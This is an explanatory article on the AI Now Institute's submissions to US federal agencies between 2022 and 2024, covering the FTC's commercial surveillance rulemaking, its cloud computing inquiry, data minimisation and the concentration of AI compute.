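# AI Now Institute's formal comments to US regulators on AI, cloud and data

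## AI Now and how federal agencies take public comment

The AI Now Institute is a research and advocacy organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the concentration of power in the technology industry. Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, and Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, founded it at New York University in November 2017, a year after they led a White House symposium on the near-term effects of AI. The institute publishes research and also writes to governments. Between 2022 and 2024, it filed comments with US federal agencies on consumer data, cloud computing and AI models, while those agencies were deciding how to respond to the AI industry.

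The AI Now Institute has operated as an independent organisation since mid-2022. It relies on foundation grants and accepts no corporate donations. Its co-executive directors are Amba Kak, a lawyer who worked on privacy and net neutrality at Mozilla, and Sarah Myers West, who studies the history and political economy of the technology industry. Whittaker, now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, remains its chief advisor.

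Its early work dealt largely with governments as users of AI. In 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, under which a public agency would disclose its automated systems and let outside experts examine them. In 2019 it wrote to a New York City task force on automated decisions and to Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. By April 2023 its emphasis had moved to tech companies, with an annual report titled *Confronting Tech Power* and an accompanying piece on how large AI models entrench the biggest firms. The change was gradual. When Whittaker testified to the House of Representatives about facial recognition in January 2020, she already discussed the industry's economics as well as the software's accuracy.

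The institute's own index shows how few of its publications are submissions to federal agencies. The AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief* listing and the longer AI Now Institute's *Publications* list contain these, under the dates on which the institute posted them:

- 22 August 2018: a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on protecting consumer rights
- 18 October 2019: comments on a proposed rule of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD)
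- 22 June 2023: a comment to the FTC on computing power and AI, for its cloud computing inquiry
- 20 December 2023: a submission to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, on guidelines for AI

The policy briefs don't cover the institute's part in the FTC's 2022 commercial surveillance rulemaking or the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 request for comment on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Readers can look for it in each proceeding's docket, the numbered public file where an agency keeps its notices and the comments on them.

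### What an agency owes the people who comment

Commenters have the strongest rights once an agency has published the text of a proposed rule, as HUD did in 2019. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider the comments and explain the final rule. Courts read this as a duty to answer significant objections, and they can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one. None of the proceedings that AI Now joined from 2022 to 2024 had reached this stage.

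An advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR) comes before a proposed rule. The agency describes a problem and asks questions without proposing rule text. It invites suggestions but does not have to answer each one. Afterwards it may propose a rule, narrow the subject or drop the matter. Commenters can make their case before the agency has committed to a text, but years of work may follow without producing a rule, and a court will rarely have anything to review.

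A request for information obliges the agency to do even less. No general statute specifies what the agency must do with the replies. Staff may use them in a report or in choosing what to investigate, or leave them in the docket. Answering is voluntary, so a company can choose how to describe its business and withhold unfavorable documents.

The FTC has a stronger way of gathering facts, the 6(b) study, named after the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency order companies to hand over information for research. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from 2021 to early 2025, told senators after a September 2022 hearing that the Commission typically publishes what it learns from such orders, often in a report (Khan, 2022, *Questions for the Record*).

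Agencies use the name "request for comment" loosely, and it carries about the same legal weight as a request for information. These requests differ in the documents they lead to. In 2023, OMB sought comment on a draft of its guidance for government use of AI, so readers can compare the draft with the final version. NTIA's 2024 request contained questions but no draft. A report was certain to follow because President Biden had ordered one, but NTIA could agree with whichever commenters it found persuasive.

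### What the FTC and NTIA can do

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act empowers it to prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The law does not mention AI or data brokers, but it applies to nearly any business. Khan told the senators that the agency's jurisdiction also covers practices affecting workers, and that the commercial surveillance notice counted workers and businesses as consumers.

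The FTC normally has to prove in each case that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, and it usually cannot fine a first offender. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. But once a rule declares a practice unlawful, the FTC only has to show that a company broke the rule, and it can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule.

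Section 18 of the FTC Act makes it hard for the Commission to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The section dates from the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, and Congress tightened it in 1980. The Commission must first issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR) and send it to its oversight committees in the House and Senate. Before proposing a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, meaning that it has issued orders against the practice or has evidence of a widespread pattern. It then publishes the proposed rule with an analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives, takes comments again, and offers an informal hearing where parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed material facts. The final rule needs another analysis, and a court will strike it down if substantial evidence does not support it.

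In 2021 the Commission dropped some extra steps it had imposed on itself, but it could not drop the ones in the statute. The process tends to take years, so an election can change the Commission's majority before it finishes. Comments that document how common a practice is, or what harm it does, are much more useful to the staff than comments that only say the practice is wrong, because the staff must have that evidence before they can go further.

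NTIA is part of the Department of Commerce, and by statute it advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It also manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum and awards broadband grants, but it has no power to make rules for AI developers. If a commenter persuades NTIA, the agency can publish a report and recommend action, but anything binding has to come from Congress or another part of the executive branch.

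### AI Now's people at the FTC

Several AI Now staff had worked at the FTC before the institute filed its 2022 and 2023 comments with the agency. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* reported their appointments on 19 November 2021. According to the FTC announcement, Whittaker became senior advisor on AI to the chair, while Kak and Myers West became senior advisors on AI. They joined the agency's "informal AI Strategy Group", attached to its Office of Policy Planning. Whittaker's term had ended by early September 2022, when she announced her move to Signal. Kak and Myers West served into 2022 and then took over as leaders of AI Now.

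Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* named two AI Now staff besides these three, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur, as FTC advisers. It found that everyone on the institute's team page in late 2023 had advised the Commission at some point.

Criticism of the FTC's outside advisers began with an August 2022 audit by the agency's own inspector general, which examined its use of unpaid consultants and experts. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the audit found that the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls and that the agency chose people without uniformity or transparency. The auditors recommended a written scope of work, an individual agreement for each consultant and a standard way of recruiting. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts*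 (2022) reported that the practice began late in the first Trump administration and that Khan expanded it in 2021.

Republicans in Congress took up the audit at once. Eight senators wrote to Khan in August 2022, and in October the House Oversight Committee's press release *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022) announced a similar letter from the House. They mainly charged that unpaid outsiders might be doing work that federal rules reserve for government officials, especially making policy. The senators pointed to 14 unpaid people in the Office of Policy Planning.

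In the FTC's reply to the senators, Khan wrote that only nine of the 14 were consultants or experts. Of the other five, three were on loan from other federal agencies, one was a management fellow and one was on a temporary assignment. She wrote that the consultants gave advice and the commissioners decided general policy. Each consultant had filed a confidential financial disclosure, attended ethics training and signed a nondisclosure agreement. She also confirmed that they saw confidential information when their duties required it. In December 2022, Murphy reported that Khan had also defended the practice to House Republicans but had not given them all the documents they wanted (*Khan defends use of unpaid consultants*, 2022).

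Kak and Myers West probably belonged to this unpaid group. Fox News quoted their job descriptions as the FTC had amended them in August 2022, and the wording closely matches what Khan told the senators about the unpaid consultants. The amendments responded to the auditors by stating that the consultants would not determine agency policy. But they also added support for staff on cases and enforcement, which the two women's original job descriptions had not mentioned.

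Khan's reply deals better with the legal complaint than with the political one. Ethics law screens advisers for financial interests, and a nonprofit researcher with no stake in any technology company passes easily. But the critics were at least as worried about shared convictions, which disclosure forms don't cover. Khan's supporters could fairly respond that agencies have always hired people with opinions, many of them from the industries those agencies regulate. The audit faulted the way the FTC ran the programme, but its published summary contains no finding that any adviser, from AI Now or elsewhere, had steered a decision.

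### Judging whether a comment had influence

After receiving a comment, an agency may cite it, repeat its argument, adopt its recommendation or act on it. A citation is easy to check and proves that someone on the staff read the comment, but agencies also cite comments to show the range of views or to reject them. A repeated argument shows that the agency came to reason similarly. It is stronger evidence of the comment's influence when the reasoning is unusual or the agency had previously reasoned differently.

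Adoption means that a specific proposal appears in an agency's report, guidance or rule. This is stronger evidence of influence if the proposal is narrow, and stronger still if it was missing from an earlier draft. Action means a binding rule, an enforcement case or an order to companies for information. It matters most to the public but is the hardest to trace to a single letter, because each step towards it brings in more evidence and more people. For example, when senators asked how an earlier study of social media companies would inform the privacy rulemaking, Khan wrote that staff would draw on the public comments, law enforcement experience and policy work such as 6(b) studies.

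Agreement between AI Now and an agency is, on its own, weak evidence that AI Now influenced the agency. If a dozen organisations urge the FTC to limit data collection and the FTC later favours limits, the outcome would very likely have been the same without any one of them. Together they may have persuaded the agency, by showing broad support or supplying different evidence, but that is no reason to credit AI Now in particular. The agency may also have held the view before anyone commented.

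Timing can also be misleading evidence of AI Now's influence. Fox News noted that the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric data in May 2023, about a month after AI Now had called for stricter regulation of such data. A month is a short time to draft such a statement, and the FTC had brought a case over facial recognition in January 2021, before any of the three advisers arrived. The article also wrongly dated the start of the FTC's rulemaking on data and algorithms to May 2023. The agency had opened it in August 2022, and Khan was discussing the comment period with senators that autumn.

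The advisers' time at the agency makes it even harder to establish who influenced whom. Fox News reported that the FTC had credited people from AI Now with help on two posts on its website in 2023 and on a report to Congress in 2022. These credits are good evidence that they had influence as advisers, but not that AI Now's docket comments did. Kak and Myers West were still FTC advisers in August 2022, when the Commission published its questions on commercial surveillance. If those questions resemble AI Now's later answers, the ideas may have reached the agency through its own staff meetings, months before the institute filed anything.

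## 2022: the FTC's commercial surveillance rulemaking

On 11 August 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the first formal step towards general federal rules on how companies handle personal data by releasing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). It published the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 22 August. The notice contained 95 numbered questions and covered lax data security and "commercial surveillance", the agency's term for the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people.

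The Commission doubted that enforcement through individual cases was enough. It could rarely fine first offenders, which put careful firms at a disadvantage against careless ones. An order to tighten security after a breach did not protect the data that hackers already held. Many privacy harms were hard to measure in dollars, and the agency lacked the resources to follow up every report of bad practice.

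### What the FTC asked

In question 43, the central one on data collection, the Commission asked whether companies should collect, keep, use or transfer data only as far as necessary to deliver the service a customer explicitly seeks, or for compatible uses. It also asked how it could tell compatible uses from incompatible ones, and whether such limits would hamper machine learning or lead free services to start charging. In another question, it asked whether it should go much further and stop companies in fields such as finance, healthcare or search from owning a business that does targeted advertising.

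The Commission asked how often algorithms make errors in areas such as housing, credit and employment, and whether companies should have to certify that their systems are accurate. It also asked whether the First Amendment would prevent it from regulating personalised services and advertisements. On discrimination, it asked whether its power over unfair practices allowed it to write antidiscrimination rules, and how it should treat proxies, meaning facts such as a postcode that can stand in for race.

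In another group of questions, on consent, the Commission asked which practices a rule should prohibit even if consumers agree to them. It had suggested an answer earlier in the notice, writing that "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant" given the scale of the practices.

The Federal Trade Commission extended its comment deadline from 21 October 2022 to 21 November. By then it had received more than 11,000 comments, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

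### AI Now's answers, given later

No AI Now comment has been found in docket FTC-2022-0053. The institute's leaders, Kak and Myers West, had an obvious reason not to file one, since they were still advising the FTC when the comment period closed. They wrote in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that ChatGPT appeared during their last month at the agency, and OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Kate Crawford, AI Now's co-founder, took part for a different research project.

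The institute's views on the FTC's questions appear in that April 2023 report and in testimony that Kak gave to a House subcommittee in October 2023, on behalf of herself and Myers West. Neither document was a filing in the rulemaking. In the testimony, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Kak (2023) asked Congress for binding rules on data minimisation, under which a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

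Minimisation rules apply whether or not a person has clicked "agree". Kak considered this essential because individuals have little bargaining power against very large technology companies, and workers have even less against an employer that installs monitoring software. She cited the FTC's notice in support, but this is weak corroboration because she was an adviser at the agency when it issued the notice.

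She also made a security argument, that nobody can steal data a company never collected or has already deleted. Her examples were the biometric records of Afghan citizens that the Taliban obtained and the data broker Kochava, which the FTC sued in August 2022 for selling data that buyers could use to trace people to reproductive health clinics and places of worship. Kochava is the better example for an FTC rule, because the Afghan records were in American-managed government databases, which a rule for businesses would not have covered.

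The competition argument is the most distinctive part of AI Now's position. Many privacy proposals restrict third-party tracking, in which an advertising company follows people across other companies' websites. Kak and Myers West argued that this helps the largest firms, because Google can learn a lot from what people do on its own services while its smaller rivals lose their main source of data. So they wanted firm limits on first-party collection for advertising too. As evidence that data can reinforce market power, they described how Facebook used Onavo, a privacy app it had bought, to monitor the popularity of rival apps. What it learned influenced its decision to buy WhatsApp.

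This only partly answers the FTC's question about whether a rule might entrench dominant companies. Any detailed rule has fixed compliance costs, which are a greater burden for a small company than for Google. The FTC raised the possibility of exempting some companies based on size, but only from disclosure requirements.

By October 2023 AI Now was applying the same reasoning to AI models. Kak asked for limits on "secondary use", the reuse of data collected in one context for another purpose, such as training a model. The institute had made a similar request to the FTC that June. Kak raised the possibility that Google could train on Gmail and Google Drive, and Microsoft on its business customers' data, while sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were starting to restrict access to their content. The strongest precedent she cited was the FTC's case against Amazon over children's Alexa recordings.

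On discrimination, Kak supported the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bill that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required impact assessments of AI systems. She warned that assessments could become a box-ticking exercise. To avoid this, she wanted independent evaluators to test systems before release and during use, and companies to abandon systems whose design makes harm inevitable. The April report was more critical of audits and argued that they should not be the main policy response. It called instead for bans on some uses, including emotion recognition at work, which relies on software said to infer workers' feelings. Another submission in the docket, Dincer and Crawford's (2022) *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project to the Federal Trade Commission*, similarly asked the agency to forbid or limit emotion recognition.

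Some of Kak's evidence supports privacy law in general better than it supports minimisation. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT over the mass collection of personal data, but it lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information and ways to opt out. An Illinois law led to a settlement that keeps the facial recognition company Clearview AI from offering its face database to most private businesses, but that law works by requiring consent. Both cases changed what an AI company did, but neither tested a minimisation rule, which would apply regardless of what users agree to.

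Kak cited figures from Walmart to show that people use their rights under California's privacy law. Walmart had reported 55,351 requests to stop the sale of personal information, 16,375 for access and 2,542 for deletion. These numbers are small for a retailer of Walmart's size, so they are better evidence for minimisation than for her point. A limit that applies by default would also protect customers who never send a request.

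### How minimisation differs from notice and consent

Suppose a grocery delivery app wants to use its customers' data in several ways. Under notice and consent, the app describes its practices in a privacy policy and the customer taps "agree". The regulator mainly has to check whether the description was true and clear. Under a minimisation rule like the one in the FTC's question 43, the regulator has to decide which of those uses the delivery service needs.

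| What the app does | Notice and consent | Data minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the delivery address | Allowed if the policy covers it | Allowed, because delivery depends on it |
| Tracks the phone's location all day | Allowed if the customer agrees | Forbidden, because the courier needs a location only during an order |
| Keeps every order indefinitely | Allowed if the policy covers it | Allowed only for as long as refunds, accounts or legal duties require |
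| Sells purchase histories to an insurer | Allowed if the customer agrees | Forbidden, because it has nothing to do with delivery |
| Trains a model to suggest groceries | Allowed if the policy covers it | Depends on what the rule treats as compatible |

The last row is the difficult case. Many customers who buy milk every week would expect an app to suggest it, but fewer would expect the company to use the same records for a general model that it sells to other retailers. A rule that defines "compatible" loosely would let companies justify almost any use, but a strict definition may block improvements that customers like. The FTC recognized this difficulty in its question, but AI Now's two documents set out the principle in much more detail than the test a regulator would apply.

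### Allies, industry and the case for leaving it to Congress

AI Now's position was close to that of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group that did file in 2022. In *Disrupting Data Abuse*, Baumohl and Bernstein (2022) also wanted a minimisation rule, and tied it to the FTC's legal powers by calling out-of-context secondary use an unfair practice. The FTC would need such an argument for a Section 18 rule. AI Now put more weight on market power, an argument that explains why the largest companies matter most but does less to show that a given practice is unfair to consumers.

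Support for limits on data collection went well beyond advocacy groups. Foley Hoag's *Thirty-Three State Attorneys General Show Support for FTC's Proposed Crackdown* described a letter in which the attorneys general of 33 states, including Texas and New York, urged the FTC to consider data minimisation and raised particular concerns about location and biometric data. So many commenters asked for much the same thing that AI Now's absence from the docket probably made little difference to the rulemaking record.

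Business groups mainly objected that the FTC had no authority to write general privacy rules. They also said the agency should pursue criminals who break into databases instead of the companies they attack. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the country's largest business lobby, began its comment by recalling its long campaign for a national privacy standard. Only Congress could fully provide one, since an FTC rule would leave many stricter state laws in place.

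The objection about authority had gained force in June 2022, when the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. A rule on how nearly every American business uses personal data could easily fit that description. The FTC's two Republican commissioners voted against issuing the notice, and both thought Congress should settle national privacy policy.

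Supporters of a rule could reply that Congress had already expressly authorized the FTC, in Section 18 of the FTC Act, to define unfair and deceptive practices by rule, and that Congress could override any such rule with a new law. Waiting for Congress could also prolong the lack of a unified national approach, which NTIA's *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Regarding Commercial Surveillance ANPR* (2022) pointed to while strongly supporting FTC rules. The ADPPA cleared a House committee in July 2022 but expired with that Congress in January 2023 without a floor vote.

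This is a good answer to the claim that the FTC could make no privacy rule at all. It is a weaker defence of a broad minimisation rule, which would have to define specific practices and meet Section 18's test of prevalence for each. A rule against selling records of people's visits to clinics, for example, would have been much easier to defend in court than one covering every secondary use of data. Kak's testimony also gives the objectors some support, since she wanted Congress to pass the ADPPA partly because it would let individuals sue, which an FTC rule could not do.

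### What became of the rule

The FTC never published a proposed rule. Three years after the notice, its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance and cited only the original notice. The listing shows the agency had not formally dropped the subject, but is poor evidence that anyone was working on it.

A rule on AI then became even less likely. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's director of consumer protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking plans, though it had other rules in mind (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). In March the agency opened early-stage proceedings on rental housing fees and on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). By late 2026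 the FTC had not proposed a commercial surveillance rule, and there was no sign that it had formally closed the proceeding.

The slow procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because the FTC completed a rule on hidden fees that it began less than three months after publishing the surveillance notice. It issued an advance notice on fees in November 2022, proposed a rule a year later, held a hearing in April 2024 and issued the final rule in January 2025. By then it had narrowed the subject to live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The surveillance notice covered data security, children, advertising, algorithms and discrimination across the whole economy. Its breadth very likely hurt it, since each topic would have needed its own evidence and defence in court. Khan's FTC had little more than two years to finish the rule before control of the agency changed.

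### Limits on single companies

Without a rule, the FTC could still impose similar limits one company at a time, as it had before 2022. Its notice listed earlier orders, including a 2021 order that made the photo app company Everalbum delete work product derived from users' data. In December 2023 the agency barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. In early 2024 it stopped the data broker X-Mode from selling sensitive location data and ordered the software company Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needed. Of these orders, Blackbaud's is the closest to a data minimisation rule, although it applies only to that company.

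The Commission can also withdraw such orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. The order had barred the company from offering a service that allegedly helped users write false product reviews. Repealing a final rule would have required another rulemaking.

The FTC has been reluctant to write AI rules, but it has still investigated AI companies. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. CBS said the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from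 Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

According to Axios, the FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs no new rule. AI Now had recommended in April 2023 that agencies enforce existing law against generative AI, though many others had too. The subpoenas demand evidence and do not establish a violation. Axios also reported that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Any order resulting from such an inquiry would bind only the companies it named, so other AI developers could continue the same practices until the FTC brought a case against them.

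## 2023: the FTC's inquiry into cloud computing

On 22 March 2023 the FTC issued a request for information on cloud computing, the business of renting out computers, storage and software over the internet. In its announcement, the FTC said it was worried about outages that spread from one large provider to many businesses, about weak security settings, and about customers with so few options that they accept poor contract terms. Comments were due by 21 June.

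AI Now filed its comment on the last day. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) focused on what the cloud business meant for AI. They asked the FTC to explore separating the largest cloud companies from their AI model businesses. They also asked it to enforce antitrust law against restrictive licences, tying and deals structured to avoid merger review, and to clarify whether cloud companies may train models on their users' data. Jai Vipra, a research fellow at the institute, led the research for the comment.

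### From larger models to three cloud companies

Vipra and Myers West began with the finding that AI models improve as they get larger. Larger models need more compute, meaning the chips, data centres and software that train and run them. Few developers can afford to build their own, so most rent it, mainly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These three companies also sell AI models, so when chips are scarce, they have a reason to put their own models first, along with those of companies they have invested in.

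OpenAI and DeepMind had each turned to a large technology company because they could not supply enough compute themselves. Microsoft had reportedly begun rationing AI hardware among its own teams. Vipra and Myers West thought open-source models offered few real alternatives, since most of their developers were adapting models that large companies had trained.

To show the cost of scale, AI Now's comment cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that the final training run of GPT-4 cost $40 million, and added that the full cost could be much higher because developers also pay for trial and error. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April 2023 that it was more than $100 million. A year later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025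 and 2026. These numbers don't all measure the same thing, but they strongly support the claim that scale was getting more expensive.

The best evidence on scarcity came later, in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report that drew on internal company documents. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of chip capacity. Another document described "hoarding behavior" by a few large customers with steep discounts. The published documents show that small developers struggled to get chips, but not that a cloud company turned away a rival to protect its own models, which is what AI Now feared.

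### Chips, data centres and software

AI Now wanted regulators to look at each layer of compute separately, because a few companies dominate several of them. In 2023 only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed competitive graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could manufacture the most advanced chips, and Vipra and Myers West thought TSMC was probably the only one ready for the next generation. The largest data centre companies could afford to lay long cables and build on cheap rural land, while smaller ones had to pay for sites nearer their customers.

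According to the comment, leading AI chips were 33 times as cost-effective as older ones, mainly because they used less energy. That figure came from an April 2020 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so it was already three years old. Nvidia has since replaced the H100, the chip developers were competing for in 2023, and the ratio depends on which generations are compared. The comment also wrongly described Google as the only cloud company with its own AI chips in use, when Amazon already had Trainium and Inferentia.

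Nvidia's software, CUDA, is the clearest example of lock-in. A developer usually writes a model in a general programming framework, which passes the heavy calculations to CUDA. CUDA turns them into instructions that run only on Nvidia's chips, and specialist engineers tune the code to get more work out of each chip. To switch to another company's chips, the developer has to rewrite and retune the code that controls the hardware. Few do, so rival chips attract less software, which gives other developers another reason to choose Nvidia.

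Suppose a small developer spends $5 million a year on Nvidia chips. A rival's chips would do the same work for 20% less, but rewriting the developer's CUDA code would cost $3 million. Switching would take three years to pay off, and by then the chips would probably be out of date. A developer spending $1 billion a year would save $200 million a year, so even if its rewrite cost ten times as much, it would recover the money in about two months. CUDA therefore probably makes switching much harder for small developers than for the largest ones.

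Anthropic's work with Amazon on Trainium fits this pattern. But Anthropic may only have exchanged one kind of lock-in for another, since Amazon offers those chips only through its own cloud. Moving between clouds can also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and FTC staff found a "move to azure" note in its public code dated 17 months later. But a single note on the code for an old model is weak evidence of how long the whole move took.

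Vipra and Myers West were less consistent about Nvidia's treatment of smaller cloud companies. They suspected that Nvidia was giving CoreWeave and Lambda Labs early access to H100s because neither designed competing chips, and suggested that this could be anticompetitive. But early access for smaller companies could also weaken Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose dominance was Vipra and Myers West's main complaint. An order that made Nvidia treat all its customers alike might have helped those three companies.

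### Whether cloud is a separate market

NetChoice (2023), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argued that cloud services are just one way to buy information technology (IT) and so belong to a much wider market. CCIA (2023), another industry association, also placed cloud within the global IT services industry. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed out that cloud companies compete with the IT departments of large businesses as well as with each other. If these groups are right, three companies' share of cloud revenue overstates their power.

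NetChoice said there were dozens, if not hundreds, of cloud providers, including Salesforce, Dropbox and Oracle. It noted that more than 200 smaller ones were approved to sell to the federal government. It also argued that new companies could enter the market easily because the technology is well understood, patents do not block them and American investors have plenty of capital.

Antitrust lawyers usually define a market by asking where customers would go if prices rose. NetChoice's argument works fairly well for a customer such as a hospital, which might move its payroll system back to its own servers. But an AI developer that needs thousands of linked chips for several months cannot get them from Dropbox, and building a data centre takes years. The developers in the 2025 study had used only cloud companies for compute on that scale. Startups also seldom have an IT department to fall back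 on. FTC staff quoted a survey by Engine, which represents startups, in which no company ran its own hosting.

NetChoice also cited research that put the three largest companies' share of cloud spending at 65% in early 2023. NetChoice's market definition is a weak answer for AI training but a reasonable one for much ordinary computing. Vipra and Myers West made NetChoice's objection easier to raise by calling the market highly concentrated without defining it or giving market shares.

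### Separating cloud from AI models

Structural separation would bar a company from owning two linked businesses. Amazon, for example, could rent out servers or sell AI models, but not both. Vipra and Myers West expected this to stop cloud companies from favouring their own models and to remove the incentive to bundle products. They also thought it would clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and slow the rush to release products.

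The main argument for separation is that the alternatives are hard to police. If the FTC only banned favouritism, it would have to check which customers got which chips, when and at what price. Separation removes the motive for favouritism, so the regulator has less to watch. Khan, the FTC's chair, already knew the idea when Vipra and Myers West filed. They cited her 2019 law review article on separating platforms from commerce.

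AI Now's precedent was the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in February 2022 after the FTC sued. Stopping a merger is much easier than splitting up an existing company, for which the FTC would normally have to prove an antitrust violation and then persuade a court that only a break-up would fix it. In September 2025, a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search still refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

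A ban on ownership would also not have covered the industry's most important relationship, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for a share of future profits but did not own it outright. Extending the ban to investments would have cut OpenAI and Anthropic off from what FTC staff later described as by far their largest sources of funding and compute. One participant in these partnerships also reported a technical benefit, telling the agency that designing chips together had improved performance for the price.

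Separation would probably do little to prevent hasty releases, since OpenAI, which set off the race with ChatGPT, was not a cloud company. The case for separation is much stronger where a cloud company controls scarce chips and sells models that compete with its customers' models. Even then, the FTC would first need evidence that such companies were denying chips to rivals. The comment showed that they had an incentive to do so but gave no example of it happening.

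### Tying and deals outside merger review

Vipra and Myers West also gave the FTC more specific leads for antitrust enforcement. They asked the agency to examine the links between CUDA and Nvidia's chips, and between Google's TensorFlow software and Google's chips, for possible tying, which means selling one product on condition that the buyer also takes another. They reported that Microsoft had threatened to charge higher fees to search engines that used Bing's results and built their own alternatives to ChatGPT. They also suspected that Microsoft had structured its OpenAI investment to avoid the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government before large mergers.

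Their evidence for that suspicion was a news article and a newsletter, which could show that the deal was unusual but not why Microsoft structured it that way. The FTC was already interested in acquisitions that escape review, and in 2021 it had published a study of 616 unreported deals by five technology companies.

Eight days after AI Now filed its comment, FTC staff published *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, which warned that companies controlling essential inputs to AI could use that control to distort competition. It also raised concerns about bundling, tying and exclusive cloud deals, according to *Generating Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. The publication closely resembles AI Now's comment, but eight days left very little time for the comment to shape it. Khan had already named cloud services and computing power as a source of market power in a *New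 York Times* article on 3 May.

In November the FTC summarised the 102 comments it had received. Commenters complained most often about software licences, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and contracts that reward customers for spending a minimum amount with one provider. Staff wrote that generative AI products rely heavily on cloud companies and that investments made in cloud credits could lock developers in. The main text of the summary names no commenter and does not discuss separation. The Center for American Progress' *Cloud Computing Providers Play a Critical Role* describes another comment to the agency about AI, filed the same day as AI Now's.

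NetChoice's complaint about Microsoft was closer to what most commenters had said. It wrote that since 2019 Microsoft had made customers buy new licences to run programs such as SQL Server on rival clouds. NetChoice had an interest in the matter, because Amazon and Google compete with Azure, but the UK's competition regulator also found in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing harmed competition in cloud services.

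On 21 November 2023, the FTC adopted a resolution that simplified how its staff issue legal demands for information in AI investigations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. A year later, Bloomberg reported that the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI. The investigation continued after Khan left as chair, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors. Of the FTC's actions, this investigation comes closest to the enforcement AI Now requested, but Microsoft's rivals had been asking for the same thing.

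### Training on users' data

Before Kak raised the issue in Congress, Vipra and Myers West told the FTC that data from services such as Gmail and YouTube gave Google an advantage that smaller developers could not match. They predicted that cloud companies would describe training as product improvement and argue that European privacy law therefore required no new consent. They wanted the FTC to say whether American law allowed this and to address the question in its surveillance rulemaking, which never produced a rule.

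On 31 May 2023, three weeks before AI Now submitted its comment, the FTC and the Justice Department charged Amazon with keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and undermining parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. Vipra and Myers West relied on the case, reading it as showing that a company cannot keep improperly held data just because the data would improve its product.

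That reading is sound, but the Amazon case is narrower than AI Now needed. It rested largely on a law that protects children under 13, and it ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the argument about product improvement. It also involved data that Amazon should already have deleted. Training on an adult's lawfully stored email is a different question, and training on a business customer's files is another, because a contract usually governs them.

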